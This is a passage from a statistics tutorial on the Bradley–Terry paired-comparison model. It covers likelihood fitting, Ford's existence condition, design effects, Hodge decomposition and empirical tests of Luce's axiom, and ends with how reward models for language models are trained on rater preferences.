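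Let w(a,b) be the number of times a beat b, m(a,b) the number of comparisons between them, and W(a) the total number of comparisons that a won. If the comparisons are independent, the logarithm of the probability of all the results, called the *log-likelihood*, is the sum of w(a,b) ln p(a,b) over all ordered pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ln p(a,b) equals s(a) − ln(exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))), so the log-likelihood becomes

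Σ W(a) s(a) − Σ m(a,b) ln(exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))),

where the first sum runs over the options and the second over the pairs. Apart from the number of comparisons of each pair, the only data in this expression are the win totals. Its derivative with respect to s(a) is

W(a) − Σ m(a,b) p(a,b),

with the sum running over a's rivals. At the maximum this is zero, so the number of wins that the fitted model expects for each option equals the number it actually had. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so any scores that match all the win totals maximise it.

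Two very different sets of results can therefore have the same fit. In the table, two groups of people make 300 comparisons of each pair.

| | a beats b | b beats c | a beats c | Total wins of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400, 300, 200 |
| Second group | 140 | 140 | 260 | 400, 300, 200 |
| Fit to either group | 184.5 | 184.5 | 215.5 | 400, 300, 200 |

The first group's proportions are all 2/3, as in the earlier example. They satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but break the product rule. The second group's majorities form a cycle: b beats a, c beats b and a beats c. The fit is the same for both groups. It gives probabilities of about 0.615 for a over b, 0.615 for b over c and 0.718 for a over c, and ranks the options a, b, c.

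In 1963 Bühlmann and Huber proved a converse: if the win totals are to contain everything the data reveal about the strengths, the model must be Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues give the argument. Take any results in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a at least once, and reverse one result of each kind. Every option loses one win and gains another, so the totals stay the same. The reversal multiplies the probability of the results by

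p(b,a)p(c,b)p(a,c) / [p(a,b)p(b,c)p(c,a)].

If this factor varied with the strengths, the data would contain information about them beyond the win totals. The factor must therefore be constant, and it equals 1 when all three options are equally strong, so it is always 1, which is the product rule. An analyst who thinks win totals are a fair summary of a tournament has thus already accepted the model. A reason to reject it would be the belief that it matters *whom* an option beat, beyond how often it met each rival.

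### The least committal probabilities

The fitted probabilities also have the greatest *entropy* among all pair probabilities that match the win totals. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, and for a single comparison it is largest when the probability is 1/2. Henery (1986) and Joe, in *Majorization, Entropy and Paired Comparisons* (1988), gave this interpretation of the fit.

The two groups in the table show why. Moving from one to the other shifts the same number of wins at each step of the cycle, which leaves the win totals unchanged. A small shift of this kind changes the total entropy in proportion to the sum of the log-odds around the cycle. At the maximum, no such shift can raise the entropy, so the log-odds must sum to zero, which is the product rule.

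The argument's first weak point is the requirement to match the totals. Jech defended it by arguing that results alone give no reason to say a team should have won more games than it did, but Hamilton and colleagues object that this ignores the bias that a finite number of games can introduce. The second weak point is the choice of entropy. Joe shows that Thurstone's normal model is also a maximum-entropy model, and Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, obtain the Cauchy curve by maximising a different function under the same constraints. So the principle leads to the logistic curve only if one already prefers the standard measure of entropy. Luce doubted that maximum entropy had much to do with choice.

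Aldous and Kolesnik also prove that Bradley–Terry models can produce essentially any possible set of expected win totals when each pair meets once. If none of the true pair probabilities is 0 or 1, a Bradley–Terry model with suitable strengths gives exactly the same expected totals. Agreement between fitted and observed win totals is therefore not evidence that the model is correct.

### When the estimates are finite

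If a beat b in all ten comparisons and neither met anyone else, no finite strengths maximise the likelihood, because increasing a's lead always makes ten wins out of ten more probable. The same problem can arise in a large data set if some group of options won every comparison with options outside it. To match the win totals, the model would have to assign probability 1 to each of those wins, but finite strengths always leave the outsiders some chance.

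Ford gave the exact condition in 1957 for the likelihood to have a maximum that is unique up to the usual common multiplier. However we divide the options into two non-empty groups, some option in the second group must have beaten some option in the first at least once. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates this as a requirement that we can reach any option from any other by steps in which each option beat the next. The condition is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, because there must be wins in both directions between the two groups.

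Hamilton and colleagues use a tournament of five teams, A to E, in which each pair meets once. The team earlier in the alphabet wins every match, except that E beats A. The fitted strengths are 7.57 for A and B, 2.75 for C, and 1 for D and E. If A had beaten E, the results would have formed a perfect ranking, and no finite strengths would exist. So when each pair meets only once, a finite fit requires a cycle in the results.

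If every choice probability is positive and the comparison graph is connected, the data will satisfy Ford's condition given enough comparisons. Ford's condition does not cover data with ties, where the analyst must also estimate how small a difference counts as a tie. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for that case.

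### Balanced designs give the Borda order

A *balanced* design compares every pair equally often. In such a design, the fitted scores rank items by total wins, or equivalently by average win rate, as Zermelo already knew. Suppose *a*'s fitted score is higher than *b*'s. Then under the fitted model, *a* beats *b* more than half the time and is more likely than *b* to beat any other item. Because the design is balanced, *a*'s expected wins exceed *b*'s. Expected wins equal observed wins, so *a* won more comparisons.

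*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that the scores and the summed fitted probabilities have the same order for any strictly increasing curve. The argument's last step, from expected to observed wins, needs the logistic curve. A maximum likelihood fit of Thurstone's normal model, for example, need not reproduce the observed win totals.

The order by average win rates is called the *Borda order*, after an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. The points system used earlier to illustrate Arrow's condition was a Borda count. In that example, a majority preferred candidate a to each of the others, yet b finished first.

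A Bradley–Terry fit can also rank an option below one that it usually beats. Let p(a,b) = 0.6, p(a,c) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.95. Option a beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6, while b's is (0.4 + 0.95)/2 = 0.675. The fit gives a, b and c strengths of about 3.09, 3.86 and 1, so it ranks b first and predicts that a will beat b only 44% of the time. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the true probabilities. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models that can give each answer any score also follow the Borda order.

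Whether the ranking is wrong depends on its purpose. If we want the option with the best chance against a randomly chosen rival, b is right. Hamilton and colleagues cite axioms that Rubinstein gave in 1980 for ranking by wins when everyone plays everyone. Huber (1963), in *Pairwise Comparison and Ranking*, found conditions under which the method has the best worst-case guarantee. But anyone who uses the scores to forecast a against b will pick the wrong option.

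Strong stochastic transitivity rules out such reversals in a balanced design. In Davidson and Marschak's version, if p(a,b) is at least 1/2, then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c) for every third option c. Suppose a beats b more than half the time. Then

- against b, a wins more often than b wins against a;
- against every other rival, a wins at least as often as b does.

Across all rivals, a has a higher average win rate than b, so it also gets a higher fitted score. The fit therefore ranks every pair in the direction of its majority, even if the product rule fails badly and the fitted probabilities are far from the true ones. Moderate transitivity does not guarantee this, since the example with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.95 satisfies it and the fit still ranks one pair against its majority. The proof concerns true probabilities, and in a small sample chance can still reverse the order of two close options.

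### The answer depends on which pairs are compared

When the product rule holds, the design affects only the precision of the estimates. Hamilton and colleagues construct two tournaments with the strengths of the running example, 4, 2 and 1. In one, every pair meets 15 times. In the other, a and b still meet 15 times, but c plays each of them 90 times. In both, the results match the expected proportions exactly, so the fit recovers 4, 2 and 1.

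When the product rule fails, the fitted strengths themselves depend partly on how often each pair is compared. The table shows what the fit returns when p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) are all 2/3.

| Pairs compared | Fitted p(a,b) | Fitted p(b,c) | Fitted p(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.718 |
| a with b, b with c | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| a with b, a with c | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
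| a with c, b with c | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the last two rows the fit declares a tie between two options of which people actually prefer one two times in three.

With four options the order itself can reverse, even under strong transitivity. Let

- p(a,b) = 0.55;
- p(a,c) = p(b,c) = p(c,d) = 0.6;
- p(a,d) = p(b,d) = 0.95.

These probabilities rank the options a, b, c, d, and a balanced design would return that order. Suppose instead that the investigator compares only a with c, c with d, and b with d. The odds in favor of the first option in each pair are 1.5, 1.5 and 19. Setting d's strength to 1 gives c a strength of 1.5, a a strength of 2.25 and b a strength of 19. These strengths reproduce all three observed proportions exactly, as always happens when the comparisons form a tree, but they imply that b beats a 89% of the time, when a actually wins 55% of their comparisons. The error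 arises because b was compared only with d, against which both a and b do very well, while a was compared only with c, against which neither does.

Comparing the three missing pairs a few times would not fix this. If the investigator compared each original pair a thousand times for every comparison of each new pair, the fit would barely change and b would still rank first. As the data accumulate, a fit of the wrong model converges to the strengths whose predictions have the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. The divergence is averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons, so rarely compared pairs have little effect on the fit.

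Singh and Davidov prove, for comparisons with a numerical margin, that a least-squares fit has the same limit for all designs only if scores account for every pair. A similar result holds for Bradley–Terry because the model fits perfectly when the compared pairs form a tree. Any pair of options can be part of a tree that connects all of them. If every tree gave the same strengths, those strengths would reproduce every pair's probability, and the product rule would hold. So whenever the rule fails, at least two designs give different strengths.

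Counting wins does not avoid the problem, because in an unbalanced design an option can have a high win rate from meeting weak rivals. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that counting methods also ignore indirect comparisons through other options. Bradley–Terry uses these, which is its main attraction when many pairs are missing, but it relies on the product rule to infer direct comparisons from them.

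### Splitting the log-odds

An earlier section split the log-odds of one triple into a part that comes from scores and a part that runs around the cycle. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) develop this *Hodge decomposition* for any comparison graph. They use least squares to choose scores whose differences are as close as possible to the observed preferences, and treat the remainder, which the scores leave out, as the cyclic part. They work mainly with numerical ratings, but the same calculation applies to log-odds.

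If the data cover every pair and each pair has the same weight, an option's score is the sum of its log-odds against all its rivals, divided by the number of options. In the earlier example, where p(a,b) = 0.6, p(a,c) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.95, the log-odds are 0.41 for a over b, 2.94 for b over c and −0.41 for c over a. They sum to 2.94 around the cycle instead of zero. A third of this, 0.98, is the cyclic part of each step. Subtracting it leaves −0.58, 1.96 and −1.39, which are, up to rounding, the differences between the scores 0.27 for a, 0.85 for b and −1.12 for c. Although b scores higher than a, a is preferred to b because the cyclic part favours a and is larger than the score difference.

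The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original log-odds. The cyclic part's share of that total measures what the scores omit. It is zero when the product rule holds, 11% when all three probabilities are 2/3, and 32% in the example just given. It is 100% for Condorcet's voters, whose 2/3 majorities form a cycle. A balanced Bradley–Terry fit to those voters gives all three options the same strength, as it would for people who had no preference.

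Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Singh and Davidov object that Jiang and colleagues gave no formal procedure for deciding when the cyclic part is too large, and they derive a statistical test for comparisons with numerical margins. The certificate is also uninformative when the comparison graph is a tree, because the cyclic part is then always zero.

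The cyclic part divides into a *curl* part, which comes from inconsistency within triangles, and a *harmonic* part, which appears only around longer cycles that the comparisons do not fill in with triangles, such as the square without diagonals discussed earlier. The harmonic part vanishes when the data cover every pair. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with food. Gourmets may disagree in circles about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and again about caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all of them may prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The inconsistency is then mostly curl, and the ranking is reliable between the groups but not within them. A large harmonic part is more worrying because it can undermine even the order of options that are far apart in the ranking.

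A Bradley–Terry fit does not return exactly the score part of the split, because the fit matches win totals, which are sums of probabilities, while the split adds up log-odds. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* explains that a balanced design recovers the score part from numerical margins but not, in general, from data that record only who won. When all three probabilities are 2/3, the results are very close, with a ahead of b by 0.468 in the fit and 0.462 in the split. When the probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.95, b is ahead of a by 0.22 in the fit and 0.58 in the split.

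The balanced fit and the split can rank the options differently. If p(a,b) = 0.62, p(a,c) = 0.8 and p(b,c) = 0.99, a has the higher average win rate, 0.71 against 0.685, so a balanced fit puts a first. The split puts b first, because winning 99% of the time counts more than three times as much as winning 80% on the log-odds scale. Strong transitivity would prevent this disagreement, since the proof for win rates also works for log-odds. An analyst who suspects cycles can estimate both parts together, as the intransitive model does. It starts from the assumption that most of the cyclic part is close to zero, but the estimates can move away from zero if the data support it.

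## Do people's choices obey the axiom and the product rule?

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, Gerard Debreu described a choice that breaks the axiom but not the product rule. A listener chooses from three recordings. One is of a piece by Debussy, and the other two are of the same Beethoven symphony, played by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5 and is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings.

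The odds of Debussy over each Beethoven recording are 3 to 2, so the strengths are 3, 2 and 2. With all three on offer, the Luce rule gives Debussy 3/7 of the choices, or about 43%. A listener who prefers Debussy to Beethoven would then choose Beethoven most of the time, merely because a second recording of the same symphony was available. Intuitively, the listener chooses a composer first, so Debussy should keep about 3/5 of the choices and the two Beethoven recordings should share the rest.

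The pair probabilities satisfy the product rule, because 3/2 × 1 × 2/3 = 1. No amount of pairwise data could reveal the problem.

Economists usually use buses as the example. *Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015) discusses a version in which a traveller chooses between a taxi and a bus, and then a bus of another colour becomes available. If all three are equally strong, Luce's model implies that adding the second bus cuts the taxi's probability from 1/2 to 1/3. Ahn and colleagues point out that this makes the model discontinuous. The taxi's probability stays at 1/3 however similar the two buses are, but jumps back to 1/2 once they are the same option.

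A model of a rat in a maze helps to show that the intuition conflicts with giving every option equal attention. Bower's *Response Strengths and Choice Probability* (1960) described a rat at a fork that looks down one alley and either enters it, with some fixed probability, or looks around again. If the rat looks at every alley equally often, it chooses each one in proportion to the probability that it enters that alley when looking at it, which is the Luce rule. The model also predicted quite accurately how many times two groups of 15 rats looked back and forth before choosing. A listener who gives equal attention to each of the three recordings would choose Debussy 3/7 of the time, as the axiom requires, but one who gives equal attention to each composer would do so 3/5 of the time.

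### Speech sounds, car colours and decoys

The earliest tests of the axiom in larger sets used speech. In an experiment Clarke published in 1957, listeners tried to identify speech sounds, and the analysis covered which sounds they mistook for which others. The axiom requires that when the list of possible answers gets shorter, the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining answers to the same sound stays constant. Bower described the results as "generally confirmatory".

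Bower studied preferences with a mock consumer survey about colour schemes for cars. He asked 170 people for their first choice from each of the six pairs and four triples that four schemes can form, and from all four together. He calculated six ratios of choice probabilities for each set size, which averaged 2.15 in pairs, 2.21 in triples and 2.19 in the full set.

These averages are close, but increases in some ratios could have cancelled decreases in others. The individual ratios were also imprecise. With 170 choices from a pair, an observed ratio of 2.15 is compatible with true odds from about 1.6 to 3. Bower said only that the data had not entirely defeated expectations.

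The *attraction effect* is a more serious problem for the axiom. Suppose one television costs $400 and has a picture rating of 6, while another costs $600 and has a rating of 8. A store adds a third that costs $450 and has a rating of 5. This decoy is cheaper than the second television but worse than the first on both price and picture, so hardly anyone should want it. Yet Huber, Payne and Puto found in 1982 that adding such a decoy can raise the share of people who choose the option that dominates it.

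This violates both the axiom and *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Debreu's listener obeys regularity, since neither Beethoven recording is more likely to be chosen when the other is available. So does any population in which each person has a fixed ranking and picks the highest-ranked option available. In *On the Multiplicative Inequality*, McCausland and Marley (2024) judge that regularity has largely held up in experiments, with the attraction effect as the notable exception.

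It is much less clear how common the effect is outside the laboratory. Most demonstrations use products described by a couple of numbers, as in the television example. Attempts to find the effect with products that people can see have often failed.

McCausland, Marley and their co-authors also tested whether individual people choose as if they drew a ranking at random on each occasion. In studies published in 2014 and 2020, the choices of all but a few people were consistent with this. This requirement is much weaker than the Luce rule, and Debreu's listener meets it. So we can reject the axiom and still hold that people choose the option with the highest total.

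Experiments have also documented other violations, such as the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more attractive when a new option makes it the middle one. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) say the best-known violation is the one Debreu anticipated. But Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, caution that most of these demonstrations use only three options and compare choices from a pair with choices from all three. The effects often conflict in direction and size, so we can't use them to determine how far off the Luce rule would be with twenty options.

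Luce accepted much of this criticism. In *The choice axiom after twenty years* (1977), he concluded that the axiom holds only under delicate conditions, but that fields such as economics may still need it as a simple approximation.

### Early tests of the product rule

The theory's best early results came from choices between pairs of options. Bower collected four tests in which the product rule predicts one choice proportion from two observed ones. Two of the tests used rats, and two used students choosing colour schemes for cars.

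| Choosers and source | First proportion | Second proportion | Predicted third | Observed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats (Young) | sugar over wheat, 55% | wheat over casein, 70% | sugar over casein, 74% | 73.8% |
| Rats (Bower) | 6 food pellets over 2, 99.2% | 4 pellets over 2, 96% | 6 pellets over 4, 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Students (Estes) | scheme R over B, 71% | scheme B over Y, 73% | scheme R over Y, 87% | 89% |
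| Students (Bower) | scheme G over B, 65% | scheme B over Y, 55% | scheme G over Y, 70% | 71% |

Bower thought the rule might be a "low-level law" for choices of this type. The predictions are impressive, but the tests are weaker than they look, because a much looser rule than the product rule could have passed them. In the last row, strong stochastic transitivity alone would require at least 65%, and with 170 students the observed 71% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

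The pellet result depends heavily on how often the rats took 2 pellets over 6, which was only 0.8% of the time. Had they done so 1.5% of the time, the predicted preference for 6 pellets over 4 would have fallen from about 84% to 73%. This is also the one row where the normal model makes a clearly different prediction, of about 74%. The observed 83.3% is only weak evidence for the logistic curve, because the normal model would match it if the true preference for 6 pellets over 2 were 99.7% instead of 99.2%.

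### Paris, Paris plus a dollar, and Rome

Similarity can also lead to violations of the product rule in paired comparisons. Suppose someone is undecided between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and chooses each half the time. Offered Paris or Paris plus a dollar, they take the dollar, say, 99% of the time. The product rule then implies that they would choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time. But one dollar should hardly affect a choice between two cities, so we would expect a figure very close to 50%.

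Strong stochastic transitivity also requires at least 99%, so the normal model and every other score-difference model fail too. So does any model in which a single number per option determines the choice and a better number always raises the option's chance of being chosen. McCausland and Marley cite *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) for the proof that such models imply strong transitivity and for experimental evidence against it. Moderate transitivity requires only 50% here.

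The snack experiment described earlier shows the same pattern in real choices. KitKat and M&M's did almost equally well against fruit snacks, so the product rule predicts that KitKat would beat M&M's only 53% of the time, but it did so 84% of the time.

Amos Tversky's *elimination by aspects* model of 1972 offers an explanation. Each option has a collection of features, or aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left. An aspect that all the remaining options share eliminates nothing, so it has no effect. For a pair,

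p(a,b) = (weight of the aspects only a has) / (weight of the aspects only one of them has).

In one example, the attractions of Paris and Rome each have a weight of 100, and a dollar has a weight of 1. A person choosing between Paris and Paris plus a dollar always chooses the latter, because the dollar is the only difference. The probability of choosing Paris plus a dollar over Rome is 101/201, or about 50.2%.

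The model also handles Debreu's example. Suppose Debussy has a total weight of 3, each Beethoven recording has a total weight of 2, and the composers have no aspects in common. In pairs, Debussy is then chosen over either Beethoven with probability 3/5, and each Beethoven is chosen over the other with probability 1/2, however much the two Beethovens overlap. When all three are offered and the Beethovens share aspects with a total weight of 1.9, the weights of all the distinct aspects add up to 3 + 1.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 5.1. Debussy wins if the first aspect picked is one of its own, which has probability 3/5.1, or 59%. If the Beethovens share nothing, Debussy's probability falls to 3/7, the Luce value.

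Overlap breaks the product rule for the chocolates but not for the Beethovens because similarity exaggerates a difference in quality. Suppose a and b have total weights of 4 and 3, of which they share 2, and neither shares anything with c. Judging by their results against c, the odds of a over b should be 4 to 3. In a direct comparison the shared weight drops out, and the odds are 2 to 1. Debreu's Beethovens are equally good, so there is no difference to exaggerate and the product rule holds.

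McCausland and Marley note that the model's choice probabilities always satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity and regularity. The model can therefore account for the trips and the recordings, but not the attraction effect.

### Celebrities, and a defence of the axiom

In 1971, Rumelhart and Greeno tested how similarity affects choices between two options. They used the names of nine celebrities: three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. For each of the 36 possible pairs, 234 students chose the person they would rather talk with for an hour. The Bradley–Terry formula did not fit the results. Restle's 1961 model, which ignores whatever the two options have in common, fitted much better. For pairs, this model has the same form as elimination by aspects.

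One reply is that the axiom holds when all the options are about equally similar to one another, and was never meant for sets that mix near-duplicates with very different things. The early successes fit this reply reasonably well, because colour schemes for a car are all of the same kind, and so are three sorts of food. The celebrities fit it too, because a politician is more like another politician than like an athlete.

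But this defence excuses the rule from almost two thirds of the triples. Nine celebrities form 84 triples. In 3 of them all the people have the same profession, and in 27 they all have different professions. The other 54, which the defence excuses, contain two people from one profession and one from another. The defence also needs a measure of similarity that does not come from the choices. Otherwise an analyst could explain away any failure by declaring two of the options similar after the fact. Rumelhart and Greeno avoided this problem by grouping people by profession in advance.

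Elimination by aspects also shows that when all pairs are equally similar, the product rule may hold even though the axiom fails. Suppose each pair among a, b and c shares an aspect with a weight of 1 that the third option lacks. Suppose also that a has aspects of its own with a total weight of 3, b has some with a total weight of 1, and c has none. In a choice between a and b, the strength of a is its own 3 plus the 1 it shares with c. The same calculation for each option in each pair gives strengths of 4 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c, as in the running example, so the product rule holds exactly.

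When all three are on offer, the weights add up to 7. Option a wins if the first aspect is one of its own, and it may also win if the first aspect is one it shares, in which case it still has to beat the other option that has it. Its probability is

(3 + 2/3 + 4/5)/7 ≈ 64%.

In choices from the full set, option b gets 29% and c gets 8%, whereas the Luce rule gives 57% for a, 29% for b and 14% for c. These choices violate the axiom even though all three pairs are equally similar.

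### Testing the product rule

A test of the product rule asks whether the mismatch between the observed proportions and the formula is larger than chance would produce. The usual method is to fit the data twice. The first fit lets each pair have its own probability, which is simply the observed proportion. The second is the Bradley–Terry fit. With w(a,b) again standing for the number of times a beat b, the test statistic is

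G² = 2 Σ w(a,b) ln(observed proportion / fitted probability),

where the sum covers both possible winners of every pair. This is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the product rule holds and the comparisons are independent and numerous, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of independent restrictions, which is (n−1)(n−2)/2 when the data cover every pair. For nine celebrities this is 28, so at the 5% level we reject the formula when G² exceeds 41.3.

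G² is about 10.7 for the group in the previous section that made 300 comparisons of each pair, with all three proportions at 2/3. The limit with one degree of freedom is 3.84, so we can reject the formula confidently. If the group had made only 30 comparisons of each pair, with the same proportions, G² would be 1.07 and we would not detect the failure.

For three options there is an even simpler test. Add the observed log-odds around the cycle and divide the sum by its standard error, which is the square root of

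Σ 1/(m p(1−p)),

where m is the number of comparisons of a pair and p is the observed proportion. If all three true probabilities are 2/3, we need about 220 comparisons of each pair for an 80% chance of detecting the violation at the 5% level.

Distinguishing the logistic curve from the normal curve takes far more comparisons. Bower noted that the two models' predictions generally differ by less than one percentage point and that it would take "literally thousands" of observations of each pair to choose between them. In the earlier example, where p(a,b) and p(b,c) were both 80%, we need about 4,200 comparisons of each pair if we estimate all three probabilities from data. If the first two probabilities are 65% and 55%, as in Bower's survey, the predictions for the third differ by about 0.1 percentage points, and we would need more than a million comparisons of the third pair even if we knew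 the first two probabilities exactly.

The tests also assume that comparisons are independent. Each of Bower's subjects chose from every pair, as did each of Rumelhart and Greeno's, so if people's tastes differ, a person's choice in one pair is informative about their choice in another. The limiting distribution of the test statistic is then not exactly chi-squared.

### Many options, few comparisons

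The standard test works poorly when there are many options and few comparisons of each pair. If fifty players all play one another once in a tournament, every observed proportion is 0 or 1. A model with a separate probability for each pair then always fits perfectly, so we learn little by comparing its fit with that of the Bradley–Terry model.

Makur and Singh (2024) developed a test for such data in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. They measure how far the true pair probabilities are from the closest Bradley–Terry model, using roughly the root mean square of the differences. With n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest distance that a test can reliably detect, whatever form the violation takes, is proportional to 1/√(nk). An investigator can therefore detect smaller and smaller average violations by adding options, without comparing each pair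 more often.

Adding options still requires many more comparisons, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Going from 20 options to 80 halves the smallest detectable distance but takes over sixteen times as many comparisons. Comparing the original pairs four times as often would also halve it. Because the result concerns an average, a violation confined to a few triples can become harder to detect as options are added.

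*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to other curves, including the normal one. The test splits the data in half, fits the scores to the first half, and uses the second half to estimate the squared gaps between the true probabilities and the fitted ones. Squaring the observed gaps would exaggerate the violation, because chance alone makes observed proportions differ from true probabilities. The test instead estimates p² from how often a won both of two separate comparisons with b, which requires at least two comparisons of the pair in the second half of the data. To set the threshold for rejecting the model, Makur and Singh simulate data that obey it and take the value that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

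Makur and Singh's test works even if the comparison graph is disconnected. It also treats "a against b" and "b against a" as different comparisons, so the first can be a game at a's home ground and the second a game at b's. A home advantage therefore counts as a violation, and a rejection need not mean that the preferences or results form cycles. Makur and Singh also applied the test to people's votes on chatbot answers.

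### Testing the axiom in larger sets

Luce saw in 1959 that his axiom would be difficult to test. He considered comparing the ratio of two options' choice probabilities when only those two are offered with their ratio when a third is added, and estimated that a reliable answer would take several thousand observations. Ahn and colleagues note that he suggested collecting them in psychophysical experiments, in which people judge things like tones or weights.

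The running example confirms his estimate. Suppose the odds of a over b are 2 to 1 in the pair but 2.2 to 1 when c is also on offer. Detecting this change takes more than 8,000 choices from each set. Debreu's violation is much larger, so if we already knew the pair probabilities, about 65 choices from all three recordings would be enough to tell 3/5 from 3/7. Experimenters can therefore find large violations with modest samples, but they need very large samples to show that the axiom is nearly true.

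Ratios are also hard to estimate when one of the options is rarely chosen. When the options are quantities, such as amounts of wine and cheese, Ahn and colleagues propose using averages instead. If a set is split into two parts that do not overlap in the space of quantities, the Luce rule requires the average choice from the whole set to lie on the straight line between the average choices from the parts. Averages are much more stable than ratios in small samples, and researchers may be able to calculate them from a store's total sales without records of individual purchases.

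Economists have developed several formal tests of IIA, but they have performed poorly. Seshadri and Ugander recount their history. McFadden, Tye and Train proposed the first in 1977, but it was biased even in large samples. Later tests estimate the model with and without one of the options and check whether the estimates agree. In simulations by Cheng and Long, these tests often rejected data that obeyed IIA, even in extremely large samples, and often accepted data that violated it.

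Seshadri and Ugander prove that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Choices can violate IIA in far more ways than they can obey it, and a general test has to guard against every kind of violation. Let d be the sum of the sizes of all the choice sets under study. In the worst case, the number of observations any test needs grows at least in proportion to √d. If the choice sets are all the pairs of n options, d is n(n−1), so this minimum grows roughly in proportion to n. If they are all the sets of two or more options, d is n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), which is 5,110 for 10 options and more than 10 million for 20. Going from 10 options to 20 therefore roughly doubles the minimum for pairs but multiplies it by about 45 for all sets.

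These are lower limits on the growth, so they do not guarantee that an efficient test exists. They do suggest that an investigator should test only the choice sets that matter for the question. For example, an investigator who will only ever offer people pairs and triples does not need to test how people choose from seventeen options.

### What happens when a model drops transitivity

An analyst can also check how much the assumption reduces accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with those of a more flexible one. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, did this for professional matches in the computer game StarCraft II and in men's tennis. Their model gives each pair of players its own log-odds. Because most pairs never met, it also limits the overall complexity of the table of log-odds, and they used the data to set how strict that limit is.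 They set aside 30% of the matches to test the predictions.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that met at least once | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Winners predicted correctly, flexible model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Winners predicted correctly, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The flexible model was clearly better for StarCraft II, but Bradley–Terry was slightly better for tennis, both in accuracy and in the likelihood it assigned to the results. If the assumption is close to true, a model that makes it has less to estimate and uses the data more efficiently.

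Lee and Chen suggest that the difference comes from the games. StarCraft II players choose among units that beat one another in cycles, so a strategy that works against one opponent may fail against another. Professional tennis players have fewer such options, and their opponents quickly find and exploit any weakness. Lee and Chen think cycles may be more common among weaker tennis players, whose skills are less balanced.

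In the flexible model's estimates for StarCraft II, 70% of the 1.25 billion triples of players violate strong stochastic transitivity. If the log-odds of every pair were independent random numbers, equally likely to favour either player, 75% would. But the count treats tiny violations the same as large ones, and most of the estimates are for pairs who never played each other. Bradley–Terry still predicted 71% of the winners, so a single strength per player captures a good deal of the pattern in who wins.

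Some of the apparent cycles may also come from players improving or declining. The StarCraft II matches run from 2010 to 2016, and neither model uses their dates. If a beat b in one year, b beat c in another and c beat a in a third, the results form a cycle even if each player's strength at the time could be described by a single number. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the tennis data cover a longer period, from 2000 to 2018, and the flexible model brought no improvement there.

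## What the Bradley–Terry loss assumes about raters

Tennis players meet many different rivals, but an answer written by a language model usually meets only one. Developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to score these answers all the same. They train a reward model on raters' choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. One step of reward-model training goes like this:

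1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a language model with careful instructions.
3. The network reads the prompt together with the chosen answer and produces one number, the score. It then does the same for the rejected answer.
4. The training algorithm calculates a loss from the difference between the two scores and adjusts the network to reduce it.

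If x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score, then

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it approaches zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. With a lead of 3 it is about 0.05. If the rejected answer leads by 3, it is about 3.05.

The logistic function of the score difference is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater picks y⁺. Minimising the average loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, as in Zermelo's treatment of chess, except that a network computes the scores from the text. If three quarters of raters prefer one of two answers, the average loss is smallest when that answer's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Training produces scores whatever the raters' preferences, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice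 Perspectives* (2026) states that the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data only if those preferences follow the logistic formula.

### From video clips to language models

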